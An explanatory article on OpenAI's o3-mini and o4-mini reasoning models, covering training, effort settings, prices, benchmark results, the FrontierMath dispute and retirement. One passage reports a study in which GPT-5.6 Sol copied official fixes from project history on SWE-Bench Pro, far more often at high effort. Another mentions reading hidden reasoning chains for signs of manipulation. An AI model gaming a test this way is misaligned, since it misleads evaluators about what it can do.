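# OpenAI o3-mini and o4-mini: small reasoning models with adjustable effort

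## What were o3-mini and o4-mini?

OpenAI o3-mini and o4-mini were small language models for problems in mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both were reasoning models, which wrote out a long chain of intermediate thinking before they answered. They cost much less to use than the company's larger reasoning models, o1 and o3, and came close to them on many technical tests. Users could choose how much thinking went into an answer. OpenAI has since shut both models down.

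### How a reasoning model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average roughly three quarters of an English word. It produces its output one token at a time, each time computing which token is likely to come next given the text so far. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first generates reasoning tokens, in which it breaks the question down and tries out approaches. OpenAI hides these tokens from the user but bills them as output. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, they also take up room in the context window, the total amount of text a model can work with in one request.

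Suppose a user asks for the last two digits of 7 to the power 2,025. The full number has more than 1,700 digits, so writing it out is impractical. The shortcut is that the last two digits of successive powers of 7 cycle through 07, 49, 43 and 01. Since 2,025 is one more than a multiple of four, the answer is 07. A chain of thought for this problem might include a false start, such as treating 2,025 as three more than a multiple of four and getting 43, followed by a check of the division and a correction. The user sees only the final 07 and perhaps a short explanation.

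The same question can illustrate the training. Its answer is a single number, so a program can mark it without human help. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is based on this kind of automatic marking. The model attempts the problem many times. Suppose five out of sixteen chains end in the correct answer, 07. The program gives those five a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make chains like the successful five more probable. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a division, become more common.

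Nobody has to write out a worked solution or grade the steps, so the method is cheap to run at scale. But a chain that reaches 07 through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one. The method also needs questions that a machine can mark. These are common in mathematics and in programming, where software can run the code against tests, but rare in fields such as literary criticism.

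OpenAI has confirmed only the outline of this for its own models. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, the company reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its mistakes and to drop approaches that weren't working. Accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more thinking time per question. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers with one attempt per problem, against 1.8 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model at the time. OpenAI did not describe the training problems or the rule for rewards. The Decoder, a technology news site, made the reasonable guess that for o3-mini OpenAI had generated science and mathematics tasks with clearly right or wrong answers.

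In the o1 post, OpenAI first gave a safety reason for hiding the chain of thought: it wanted to be able to read the chain for signs that a model was manipulating its user. That works only if training has not taught the model to keep its chain presentable, and an unpolished chain may contain things a company would not want customers to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Users of o1 saw a summary written by the model instead. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* that OpenAI made o3-mini's display easier to follow a week after the model's release. The change came soon after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese rival that showed its reasoning openly.

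### From o1-preview to o4-mini

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview (an early version of o1) and the smaller o1-mini, in September 2024. It priced o1-mini 80% below o1-preview for developers and presented it as a model for tasks that depend more on reasoning than on broad general knowledge. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3 and o3-mini. It released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, replacing o1-mini in ChatGPT, and released o3 and o4-mini together on 16 April 2025. Despite its name, o4-mini was the cheaper companion to o3, and OpenAI did not release a full-size o4 with it.

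### What o3-mini could do

Developers use OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive replies. OpenAI (2025) announced in its release post that o3-mini was its first small reasoning model with function calling and Structured Outputs, which make a model easier to build into a product. With function calling, a developer describes a function to the model, such as one that looks up train times. When the function would help, the model outputs a request that names it and supplies the inputs, and the developer's program runs it and sends back the result. Structured Outputs makes the model's reply follow a format the developer has set in advance, so that another program can read it.

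Developers could also attach standing instructions to every prompt from their customers. In o3-mini's system card, which reports the model's safety testing, OpenAI (2025) described training the model to put OpenAI's system messages above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's, when instructions conflict.

o3-mini worked with text only, and OpenAI advised developers who needed visual reasoning to stay with o1. ChatGPT did gain file and image uploads for o3-mini on 12 February 2025, according to Wikipedia. The model could also search the web in ChatGPT and link to what it found, a function that OpenAI called an early prototype.

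ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers could send o3-mini 150 messages a day, up from 50 with o1-mini, and could switch to o3-mini-high, a version that reasoned for longer. Pro subscribers had unlimited access to both. Free users could try o3-mini by selecting the "Reason" button, which was the first time OpenAI had offered them a reasoning model in ChatGPT.

### What o4-mini added

o4-mini differed from o3-mini in its handling of images and tools. OpenAI (2025) reported at the launch that o3 and o4-mini were its first models to use images inside the chain of thought. A user could upload a photograph of a whiteboard, even a blurred or upside-down one, and the model could rotate it or zoom in partway through its reasoning. o4-mini could not generate images itself, but in ChatGPT it could call a separate tool that did.

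The other tools in ChatGPT included web search, a Python interpreter and analysis of uploaded files. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini both to operate tools and to decide when to use them. The right choice depends on the question. The question about powers of 7 takes one line of Python and no reasoning about repeating endings, a question about today's news needs a search, and a simple sum needs neither. OpenAI gave the example of asking how California's energy use in the coming summer would compare with the year before. The model could search for utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph, and search again if the first results were inadequate. However, OpenAI produced its published demonstrations with o3, so they are weaker evidence of how well o4-mini handled long sequences of tool use.

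At launch, o4-mini in the API could call functions that developers supplied, but OpenAI had not yet added its built-in search and code tools. In ChatGPT, the model immediately replaced o3-mini for paying users, with the same message limits, and free users could try it through a button now marked "Think".

The two models had the same stated token limits. OpenAI's *o4-mini*, the model's page in the developer documentation, lists a context window of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, and a maximum output of 100,000 tokens. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same figures for o3-mini. Reasoning tokens counted against these limits, so a hard problem left less room for documents and for the visible answer. The newer o4-mini had training data up to June 2024, while o3-mini's ended in October 2023.

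Small models are weaker than large ones mainly in factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20% correctly and o3 49%. OpenAI (2025) noted in the two models' system card that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to produce more false claims. Search could make up for some of this, but o4-mini was at its weakest when users asked it for a date or a name without search.

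OpenAI also rated each model under its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for judging whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm. It rated o3-mini medium risk overall. The model was the first OpenAI model to reach medium for autonomy, because of its coding and research engineering, though it still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research. By April OpenAI had revised the framework, and it rated o4-mini below the new "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Because the categories had changed, the two ratings do not show whether the risk rose or fell.

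### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI called both models small but never published their parameter counts, so outsiders could judge their size only by price and speed. It described the training data by source, without giving quantities or proportions. The o3-mini system card mentions publicly available data and datasets developed in-house. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI added data from partners and material that users, trainers and researchers had provided or generated. In its April release post, OpenAI wrote that it had increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning by another factor of ten while developing o3, but it gave no comparable figure for o4-mini.

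It also did not explain how it made the small models. One common route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another is to train a smaller model from the start on a narrower diet. For o1-mini OpenAI had at least sketched an answer: a smaller model, with initial training weighted towards science and mathematics, that then went through the same reinforcement learning as o1. It published no such sketch for o3-mini or o4-mini. Distillation from o3 or from some unreleased model would fit what outsiders could observe, and so would a repeat of the o1-mini recipe. (The documentation page for o4-mini does mark distillation as "not supported", but in a list of features for developers, which has no bearing on the model's own origin.)

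OpenAI's documents do not establish whether the two models' ability came mainly from reinforcement learning on a small model or from training on a stronger model's outputs. Other developers could hope to repeat the first approach without owning a large model, but the second requires someone to have built a stronger model already.

### Retirement

o3-mini disappeared from the ChatGPT menu for paying users less than eleven weeks after its release, when o4-mini took its place. o4-mini lasted ten months there. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4o and two other older models, and that nothing would change in the API for the time being.

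The API notice followed on 22 April 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the official list of withdrawn models, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both o3-mini and o4-mini. The table also includes related models. Its entry for o3 comes from the list as updated by November.

| Model | Released | API shutdown | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 28 July 2025 | o3 |
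| o1-mini | September 2024 | 27 October 2025 | o4-mini |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | due 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |

It is slightly odd that OpenAI pointed users of o3-mini, the older and weaker of the two minis, to the bigger replacement model, Sol. OpenAI also named Sol as the substitute for the full-size GPT-5, and Terra as the substitute for GPT-5 mini. It gave no reason for the choice.

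The shutdown appears to have gone ahead on schedule. Two weeks beforehand, *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (Digital Matters, 2026) still listed both minis for that date. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported on 27 October that OpenAI had carried out the withdrawal, though its only examples are versions of GPT-4 and o1. By November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns included neither mini.

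On the same day, OpenAI shut down the versions of o4-mini that customers had adapted with their own training data. On OpenAI's developer forum, under *Deprecation notice*, one user objected that many people had spent disproportionate amounts of time on such versions. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Without such an arrangement, nobody outside the company can now run o3-mini or o4-mini, or repeat the tests that outsiders ran on them in 2025, because OpenAI never released the models' parameters.

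## What did the effort setting change, and what did an answer cost?

The effort setting changed how many reasoning tokens o3-mini and o4-mini generated before answering, and therefore what each answer cost. Developers chose low, medium or high effort for each API request. In ChatGPT, o3-mini ran at medium effort and the o3-mini-high option ran at high. At medium effort, o3-mini took an average of 7.7 seconds to respond, compared with 10.2 seconds for o1-mini.

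o4-mini came with a matching o4-mini-high. OpenAI ran its launch benchmarks at high effort, so subscribers who left the menu on plain o4-mini were not using the configuration that had earned the published scores.

The API reports the exact number of reasoning tokens only with the response, so developers can't know it beforehand. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, it ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Developers who need a firm limit can set a maximum number of output tokens. Unlike the effort setting, this maximum cuts the model off when it is reached, possibly before any visible answer, and the developer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

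### How the setting probably worked

OpenAI never explained how it built the effort setting into o3-mini, and *Reasoning in High Gear* noted that the company did not disclose how many tokens each level used. The best clue is OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models released in August 2025. It reports that OpenAI trained both models to support low, medium and high reasoning. The user selects a level by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A higher level makes the chain of thought longer on average. In these models, the setting is therefore an instruction that the model has learned to follow, and the same parameters are used at all three levels.

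OpenAI does not describe how training taught the model to match its reasoning length to each phrase. One plausible method is to subtract a little reward for every token, and more when the prompt asks for low effort. On the earlier question about the last two digits of 7 to the power 2,025, a "low" response that reached 07 in 100 tokens would then get a higher reward than one that took 400 tokens because it checked the division twice. Under "high", the second check would barely reduce the reward. Over many problems, the model would learn to skip such checks under "low" and make them under "high".

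The claim that o3-mini worked like the gpt-oss models is an inference, based on their having the same three effort levels and on OpenAI's statement that it trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for o3. OpenAI could have used another method for o3-mini, or even a separately trained version for each level. Outsiders couldn't check, because they could only compare the answers and count the tokens.

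### What more thinking bought

In its release post for o3-mini, OpenAI compared each effort level with its older models. The table gives the comparison for the AIME mathematics exam, GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), and Codeforces programming contests.

| o3-mini's effort | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about equal to o1-mini | above o1-mini | above o1-mini |
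| Medium | about equal to o1 | about equal to o1 | about equal to o1 |
| High | above o1 | about equal to o1 | above o1 |

In mathematics, then, changing the effort setting was enough to raise performance from the level of OpenAI's previous small model to that of its previous large one. The setting made less difference in science, where even high effort only matched o1. This may be because science questions often depend on specific facts, and more reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

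These comparisons are the developer's own. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) ran a larger independent test in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*. They gave o1-mini, and o3-mini at medium and high effort, 4,428 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and used another language model to mark the answers against reference solutions. At high effort, o3-mini's accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher than at medium, but it used more than twice as many reasoning tokens, including over 50,000 on some problems. It used more tokens on all the problems, even those it could already solve at medium effort.

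High effort used at least twice as much reasoning as medium and produced four more correct answers per 100 problems. Each additional correct answer took at least as much extra reasoning as medium effort uses on 25 average problems. This could still be worthwhile for someone who needs one hard problem solved, but it is a poor default for a company with a million routine requests.

o3-mini at medium also beat o1-mini with chains of about the same length, so the improvement between the two generations did not come from longer thinking.

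In the same data, longer chains were more often wrong, even after Ballon and colleagues adjusted for subject and difficulty. Each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a fall in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium and 0.81 for o3-mini at high. Ballon and colleagues suggest that models may reason for longer on problems they cannot solve, or that a longer chain may have more chances to go wrong. The first explanation probably accounts for much of the pattern, because high effort lengthened the chains across the board and overall accuracy still rose. The adjustment for difficulty also used only four broad tiers, which cannot capture everything that makes a particular problem hard for a particular model. The pattern therefore does not prove that a shorter chain would have got a wrong answer right.

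Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, could control difficulty more finely because their puzzle comes in any size. In Tents, the player places tents on a grid so that every tree has its own tent beside it, no two tents touch, and the number in each row and column matches a given total. A simple procedure can solve the puzzle in time proportional to the number of cells. Estermann and Wattenhofer gave o3-mini and three competing models the grids as text and asked for the completed grid in a single response, without running code.

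On the puzzles that o3-mini solved, its token use rose roughly linearly with the number of cells, and more steeply at higher effort. At high effort, it solved grids of up to 10 by 10, larger than it could manage at lower settings, but it also used more tokens on small grids that the lower settings could solve.

None of the models solved a puzzle with more than 100 cells. o3-mini's token use peaked at about that size and then fell, so it used fewer tokens on puzzles too large for it to solve than on the hardest ones it could. The three other models showed no such peak. The study was small, costing about $80 in total, and covered only one kind of puzzle, but it is evidence that o3-mini did not keep adding reasoning as problems got harder.

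Both studies suggest that the setting acted roughly as a multiplier on token counts. At high effort, Ballon and colleagues found that the spread of token counts looked like a stretched copy of the spread at medium, and Estermann and Wattenhofer found a steeper line. If high effort had only raised a limit on the length of the chain of thought, the model would have used the same number of tokens on easy problems at every level, because it would never have reached the limit. The pattern fits a model that has learned to think for longer or shorter depending on the setting, as gpt-oss has.

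There is less evidence on how the content of the reasoning changed. On 100 programming tasks, *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that o3-mini's reasoning at the three effort levels differed more in wording than in meaning. For o4-mini, OpenAI published curves of score against cost. On the 2025 AIME, o4-mini's curve lay above o3-mini's throughout, so it scored higher for the same cost.

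### The price of one answer

OpenAI charged developers one rate for input tokens, which make up the prompt, and a higher one for output tokens, which include the hidden reasoning. o4-mini cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI. o3-mini cost the same, according to OpenAI's *o1-mini*, the documentation page for an older model that also had these rates. The larger o1 model cost $15 and $60, according to OpenAI's *o1*.

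Suppose a developer sends o3-mini a 1,000-token prompt and the model generates 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning. The input costs 1,000 × $1.10 / 1,000,000, or $0.0011. The output costs 10,000 × $4.40 / 1,000,000, or $0.044. The total is about four and a half cents. The table repeats the calculation for the larger models.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the answer | Multiple of the small models' cost |
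|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and o4-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | $0.045 | 1 |
| o1 | $15 | $60 | $0.615 | 13.6 |
| o3 at launch | $10 | $40 | $0.41 | 9.1 |
| o3 from 10 June 2025 | $2 | $8 | $0.082 | 1.8 |

The prompt accounts for only about 2% of the small models' cost. Almost all the rest depends on the length of the model's reasoning, so the effort setting had a large effect on cost.

The last two rows describe the same model. Willison (2025) reported that OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% on 10 June 2025, and that an employee credited continuing work on making the model more efficient to run. o4-mini's price did not change. Less than eight weeks after the two models came out together, o4-mini had gone from costing about a ninth as much as o3 to more than half as much. Developers who had chosen o4-mini only to save money now had much less reason to accept its weaker factual knowledge.

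In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported new rates per million input and output tokens of $0.20 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that family, and $2 and $12 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The sample answer would cost about 1.2 cents with Luna, roughly a quarter of the o3-mini price. It would cost about 12 cents with Terra, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement for o4-mini, or 2.7 times the o4-mini price. The actual change in a customer's bill depends on how many tokens Terra needs for the same job.

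### Why price per token misleads

The table's costs are based on 10,000 output tokens for every model, but in practice the models use different amounts. After the June price cut, an o3 answer of that length cost as much as an o4-mini answer of about 18,400 tokens. If o4-mini needed more tokens than that, it cost more than o3. Ballon and colleagues measured a larger difference than this between two effort levels of o3-mini, so a developer who ran o4-mini at high effort could easily have paid more than one who ran o3 at a lower setting.

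The small models could produce far more tokens than o1 for the same cost. An o3-mini answer would have needed almost 140,000 output tokens to cost as much as a 10,000-token answer from o1, which is more than o3-mini's limit of 100,000.

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on later models, using 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had almost the same accuracy, 84.5% and 83.0%, and the reported costs imply the same output price of $25 per million tokens. But Opus 4.6 used an average of 28,582 tokens per problem and Opus 4.7 used 7,481, so the full set of answers cost $142.90 with Opus 4.6 and $37.40 with Opus 4.7.

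Using more tokens can also cancel out a lower price per token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at its maximum effort, had a much lower price per token than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at medium, yet its full run cost $12.60, compared with $9.50 for GPT-5.4, and it was slightly less accurate. But the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and still cost only half as much, because its price per token was lower by an even larger factor. Du and colleagues selected problems on which models differed most in response length, so the gaps on everyday requests are probably narrower.

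The useful figure is the cost per correct answer on the developer's own tasks, and that requires a trial run.

### Effort settings in 2026

OpenAI's newer models have kept the setting. Its possible values are now "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" (extra high) and "max", although individual models support only some of them. Medium remains a common default. OpenAI advises developers to use extra-high effort only when their own tests show a clear benefit.

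The returns from higher effort can look much as they did with o3-mini. In OckBench, GPT-5.5 answered 86.0% of the problems correctly at medium effort, with an average of 4,692 tokens and a total cost of $28.20. At extra-high effort it reached 90.0%, with an average of 13,271 tokens and a total cost of $79.60. It got eight more of the 200 problems right for an extra $51.40, or about $6.40 each, compared with about 16 cents per correct answer at medium effort.

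More effort can also make results worse. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models seven images from inside a simulated physical apparatus and asked them to work out which hidden controls someone had operated at each of six steps. An answer counted only if all six steps were right. On 200 such questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 15.5% at low effort to 8.0% at high effort, while that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%.

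Sol's results were also uneven. Its score rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on an apparatus that shows stress in a transparent material, though with ten questions per apparatus, that drop is only two answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that more reasoning can lead a model to consider more details of an image, which it may then misread. Alternatively, Gemini's longer reasoning chains may have hit the output limit, which was the same at both effort levels, though a follow-up request to complete unfinished answers should have caught some of those cases.

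Gemini 3.8 Flash also did no better at high effort than at medium in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis on business databases. It scored 18.3 at low, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 24.6, 35.9 and 43.6 at the same settings, and 49.5 at extra-high. Gemini still did clearly better at high effort than at low, so its drop in CaveBench is not typical of how it responds to more effort.

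Choosing the wrong effort level has become more expensive because models now often work as agents that take dozens of steps, and the setting applies to each one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models across their effort levels. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of such a task in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Part of the increase came from extra steps, since the agent rereads its growing history at each one. According to OpenAI's guide, its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, but any savings in this study were too small to bring the cost of high effort close to that of low effort.

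Turning reasoning off did not always save money either. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 steps without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and the tasks cost 4.6 times as much.

Sun and colleagues also found that higher effort sometimes failed on tasks that lower effort had solved. In one set of 89 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort solved five tasks it had failed at high effort, but failed eight it had solved. They ran each task only once per level, though, and in a repeated trial such reversals were about as frequent as chance would produce. Their evidence on copying is stronger. The original SWE-Bench Pro files included the project's history, where an agent could find the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high fell from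 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort therefore came from looking up the fix more often.

They suggest starting every task at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only if the result fails a check. For all eight models, this succeeded at least as often as always using the highest effort, and it cost less for most of the proprietary ones. The method requires a reliable check, such as a set of software tests.

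## How good were they at mathematics, science and coding?

At high effort, o4-mini roughly matched the much more expensive o3 on OpenAI's own tests of mathematics, science and programming, and o3-mini matched or beat o1 on most of them. Both small models were far weaker at writing proofs and recalling facts. On FrontierMath, a set of hard unpublished mathematics problems, outside testers found that o3-mini scored about a third of what OpenAI had reported.

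### The main tests

AIME is an American high-school mathematics exam in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and contestants have an average of 12 minutes per question. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Codeforces gives each contestant a rating, as in chess, and a contestant rated 400 points above a rival should finish ahead about ten times out of eleven.

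SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the four to ordinary paid work. The model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a reported problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The model can't see the tests that will check the fix.

The table shows OpenAI's results. The percentages are pass@1 scores, the share of questions a model solved on a single attempt.

| Test | o1 | o3-mini | o3 | o4-mini |
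|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, no tools | 74.3% | 87.3% | 92% | 93% |
| AIME 2025, with Python | – | – | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 75.7% | 77.0% | 83.3% | 81.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,891 | 2,073 (no tools) | 2,706 (with a terminal) | 2,719 (with a terminal) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.0% | 49.3% | 69.1% | 68.1% |

Most of these figures come from charts that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models. The o1 percentages are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, and the o1 Codeforces rating comes from the December 2024 preview of o3. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists rounded AIME 2024 scores for o3 and o4-mini. For o3-mini, the chart captions in OpenAI's release post list 83.6% on AIME and 48.9% on SWE-bench, but the company's later documents consistently list 87.3% and 49.3%.

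### How much the differences mean

AIME has two versions each year, so a full year's set has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. On the 2024 exam, o4-mini beat o3 by about a third of a question and beat o3-mini by less than two questions. Fractions arise because OpenAI averages over repeated attempts. o3-mini beat o1 by about four questions. In science, o3 beat o4-mini by about four questions out of 198.

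Tools make AIME much easier. A few lines of Python can solve a question that asks how many numbers below 1,000 have some property, with no insight needed. OpenAI warned against comparing o4-mini's 99.5% score with tools to the scores of models that had none. Without tools, o4-mini scored about 93% on the 2025 exam and o3-mini scored 86.5%.

The Codeforces row mixes the two conditions, because o4-mini had a terminal to run its programs and o3-mini did not. In the same chart, a terminal raised the larger gpt-oss model's rating by 159 points and the smaller one's by 286. If o4-mini gained about as much, most of its 646-point lead over o3-mini came from the model rather than the terminal.

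Published exams carry another risk, since the answers may have been in a model's training data. The 2024 AIME took place before o4-mini's training data ended, and the 2025 exam afterwards. o4-mini scored about the same on both, which suggests that leaked answers did not inflate its result. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, an independent check by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, combines outside runs of the 2025 AIME, mock AIME papers harder than the real ones, and a tournament held by Harvard and MIT students. At high effort, o4-mini scored 85%, level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model did better until xAI's Grok 4 reached 88%.

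### Coding scores and the software around the model

SWE-bench results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI tested a slightly earlier version of the model and reported 61% with an internal scaffold built for repeated editing and debugging. With Agentless, a simpler public scaffold, o3-mini scored 39%. This 22-point gap is larger than the gap between o3-mini and o4-mini in the table.

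The set-up also determines whether o3-mini or o1 scores higher on SWE-bench. With Agentless, o1 scored 48%, nine points above o3-mini, but the later table puts o3-mini eight points above o1.

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on its systems. If those tasks counted as failures, o4-mini's score would fall from 68.1% to 65.0%. In the April tests, OpenAI also gave the models a context of 256,000 tokens, more than the 200,000 available to customers using o4-mini. It estimated that this raised o4-mini's success rate by about 3%.

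Other coding tests separated the small models more clearly from the large ones. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs, and a model is credited with the fee for each job it completes. OpenAI reported totals of $160,000 for o1 and $90,000 for o3-mini, but later corrected faults in the test that had affected such totals. On Aider's polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages, o3 scored 81% and o4-mini 72%, both at high effort, according to results on AI Stats that did not come from OpenAI. o4-mini was therefore further behind o3 as a programmer than their near-tie on SWE-bench suggests.

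### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from original problems, so that no model could have learned the answers from the internet. The problems range from advanced undergraduate work to research mathematics. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, so that it can be marked automatically. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2% of the problems.

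When OpenAI released o3-mini, it reported that the model at high effort, with a Python tool, had solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of those in the hardest tier. OpenAI called the figures provisional. Epoch AI then tested the public version at high effort, and it scored 11%.

Access to Python can't explain the difference, because Epoch AI's set-up included it too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that the institute took no part in OpenAI's runs, and suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing time, or a different selection of problems.

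The selection can account for only part of the gap. OpenAI appears to have used an early version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later one with 290. In Epoch AI's test, o3-mini solved 11% of the problems, or about 32. If the later version contained all the early problems, o3-mini solved at most about 32 of those 180, or 18%, while OpenAI's figure requires about 58.

Direct evidence supports the computing-time explanation. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had access to the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run. In a comment on the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer said the chains of reasoning were extremely long, and that the model often caught its own errors and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. Glazer was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from o3-mini. Both scores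 may therefore be accurate. o3-mini scored 32% with resources that OpenAI did not sell, so the 11% is a better guide to what customers received.

OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its full-size model, o3, in December 2024, but Epoch AI's test of the released model in April 2025 also gave a lower result, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. In Epoch AI's tests, o4-mini scored 19% at medium effort, higher than o3-mini.

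The dispute drew more attention because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions for all but a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

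With access to the solutions, OpenAI could have trained on them. The 11% score is evidence against this, at least for the released model, because a model that had memorised the answers should have produced them in Epoch AI's test as well. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI used FrontierMath to choose between versions of a model or scaffold, in which case part of the chosen version's score might come from a good fit with these particular problems.

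### o4-mini against human mathematicians

A score of 19% or 32% means little without a human score to compare it with, so Epoch AI held a contest at MIT for about forty people, a mix of outstanding undergraduates and specialists with more advanced training. Eight teams of four or five had 4.5 hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. They could use the internet and write code but could not use generative AI.

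o4-mini at medium effort solved five of the 23 problems, or 22%. The teams averaged 19%, with most between 13% and 26%. Together they solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right, and these included all five that o4-mini solved. The model's lead over the average team was less than one problem, so the contest showed rough parity at best.

It's unclear which of these figures is the right human baseline. The harder problems covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had specialists in all four, so the 19% average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined 35% is too generous to people, because it counts up to eight human attempts at each problem and only one by the model.

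The contest was also harder than the benchmark as a whole. Research-level problems made up 70% of it, compared with 40% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, which raised the team average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment gives o4-mini about 37%, and it scored only 19% on the full benchmark, perhaps because the easier problems in the contest were unusually easy for their tier. If the adjustment overshot by the same proportion for people, the human range would fall to roughly 15–27%, which includes o4-mini's score. Epoch AI's own guess for the human range was 30–50%.

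o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite one. People would probably have improved more than the model if the contest had lasted a week.

In May 2025, thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley to write problems that they could solve but a chatbot based on o4-mini could not. Each success earned $7,500. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reported that they found ten such problems. Ken Ono, a number theorist, described watching the model solve a "good Ph.D.-level problem" in about ten minutes. Ono was a paid consultant for Epoch AI, which hosted the meeting. There was no published count of the problems the model solved, so the meeting does not provide a score. Another participant, Yang Hui He, worried about "proof by intimidation", by which he meant that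 people would trust the model because of its confident tone.

### Written proofs

AIME and FrontierMath check only the final answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write full proofs, using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Strong AIME results help students qualify for this contest. Each model attempted every problem four times at its highest effort. Two experienced competitors graded each solution out of seven points, for a maximum of 42.

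| Model | Average points out of 42 | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2% |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 3% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 30% |

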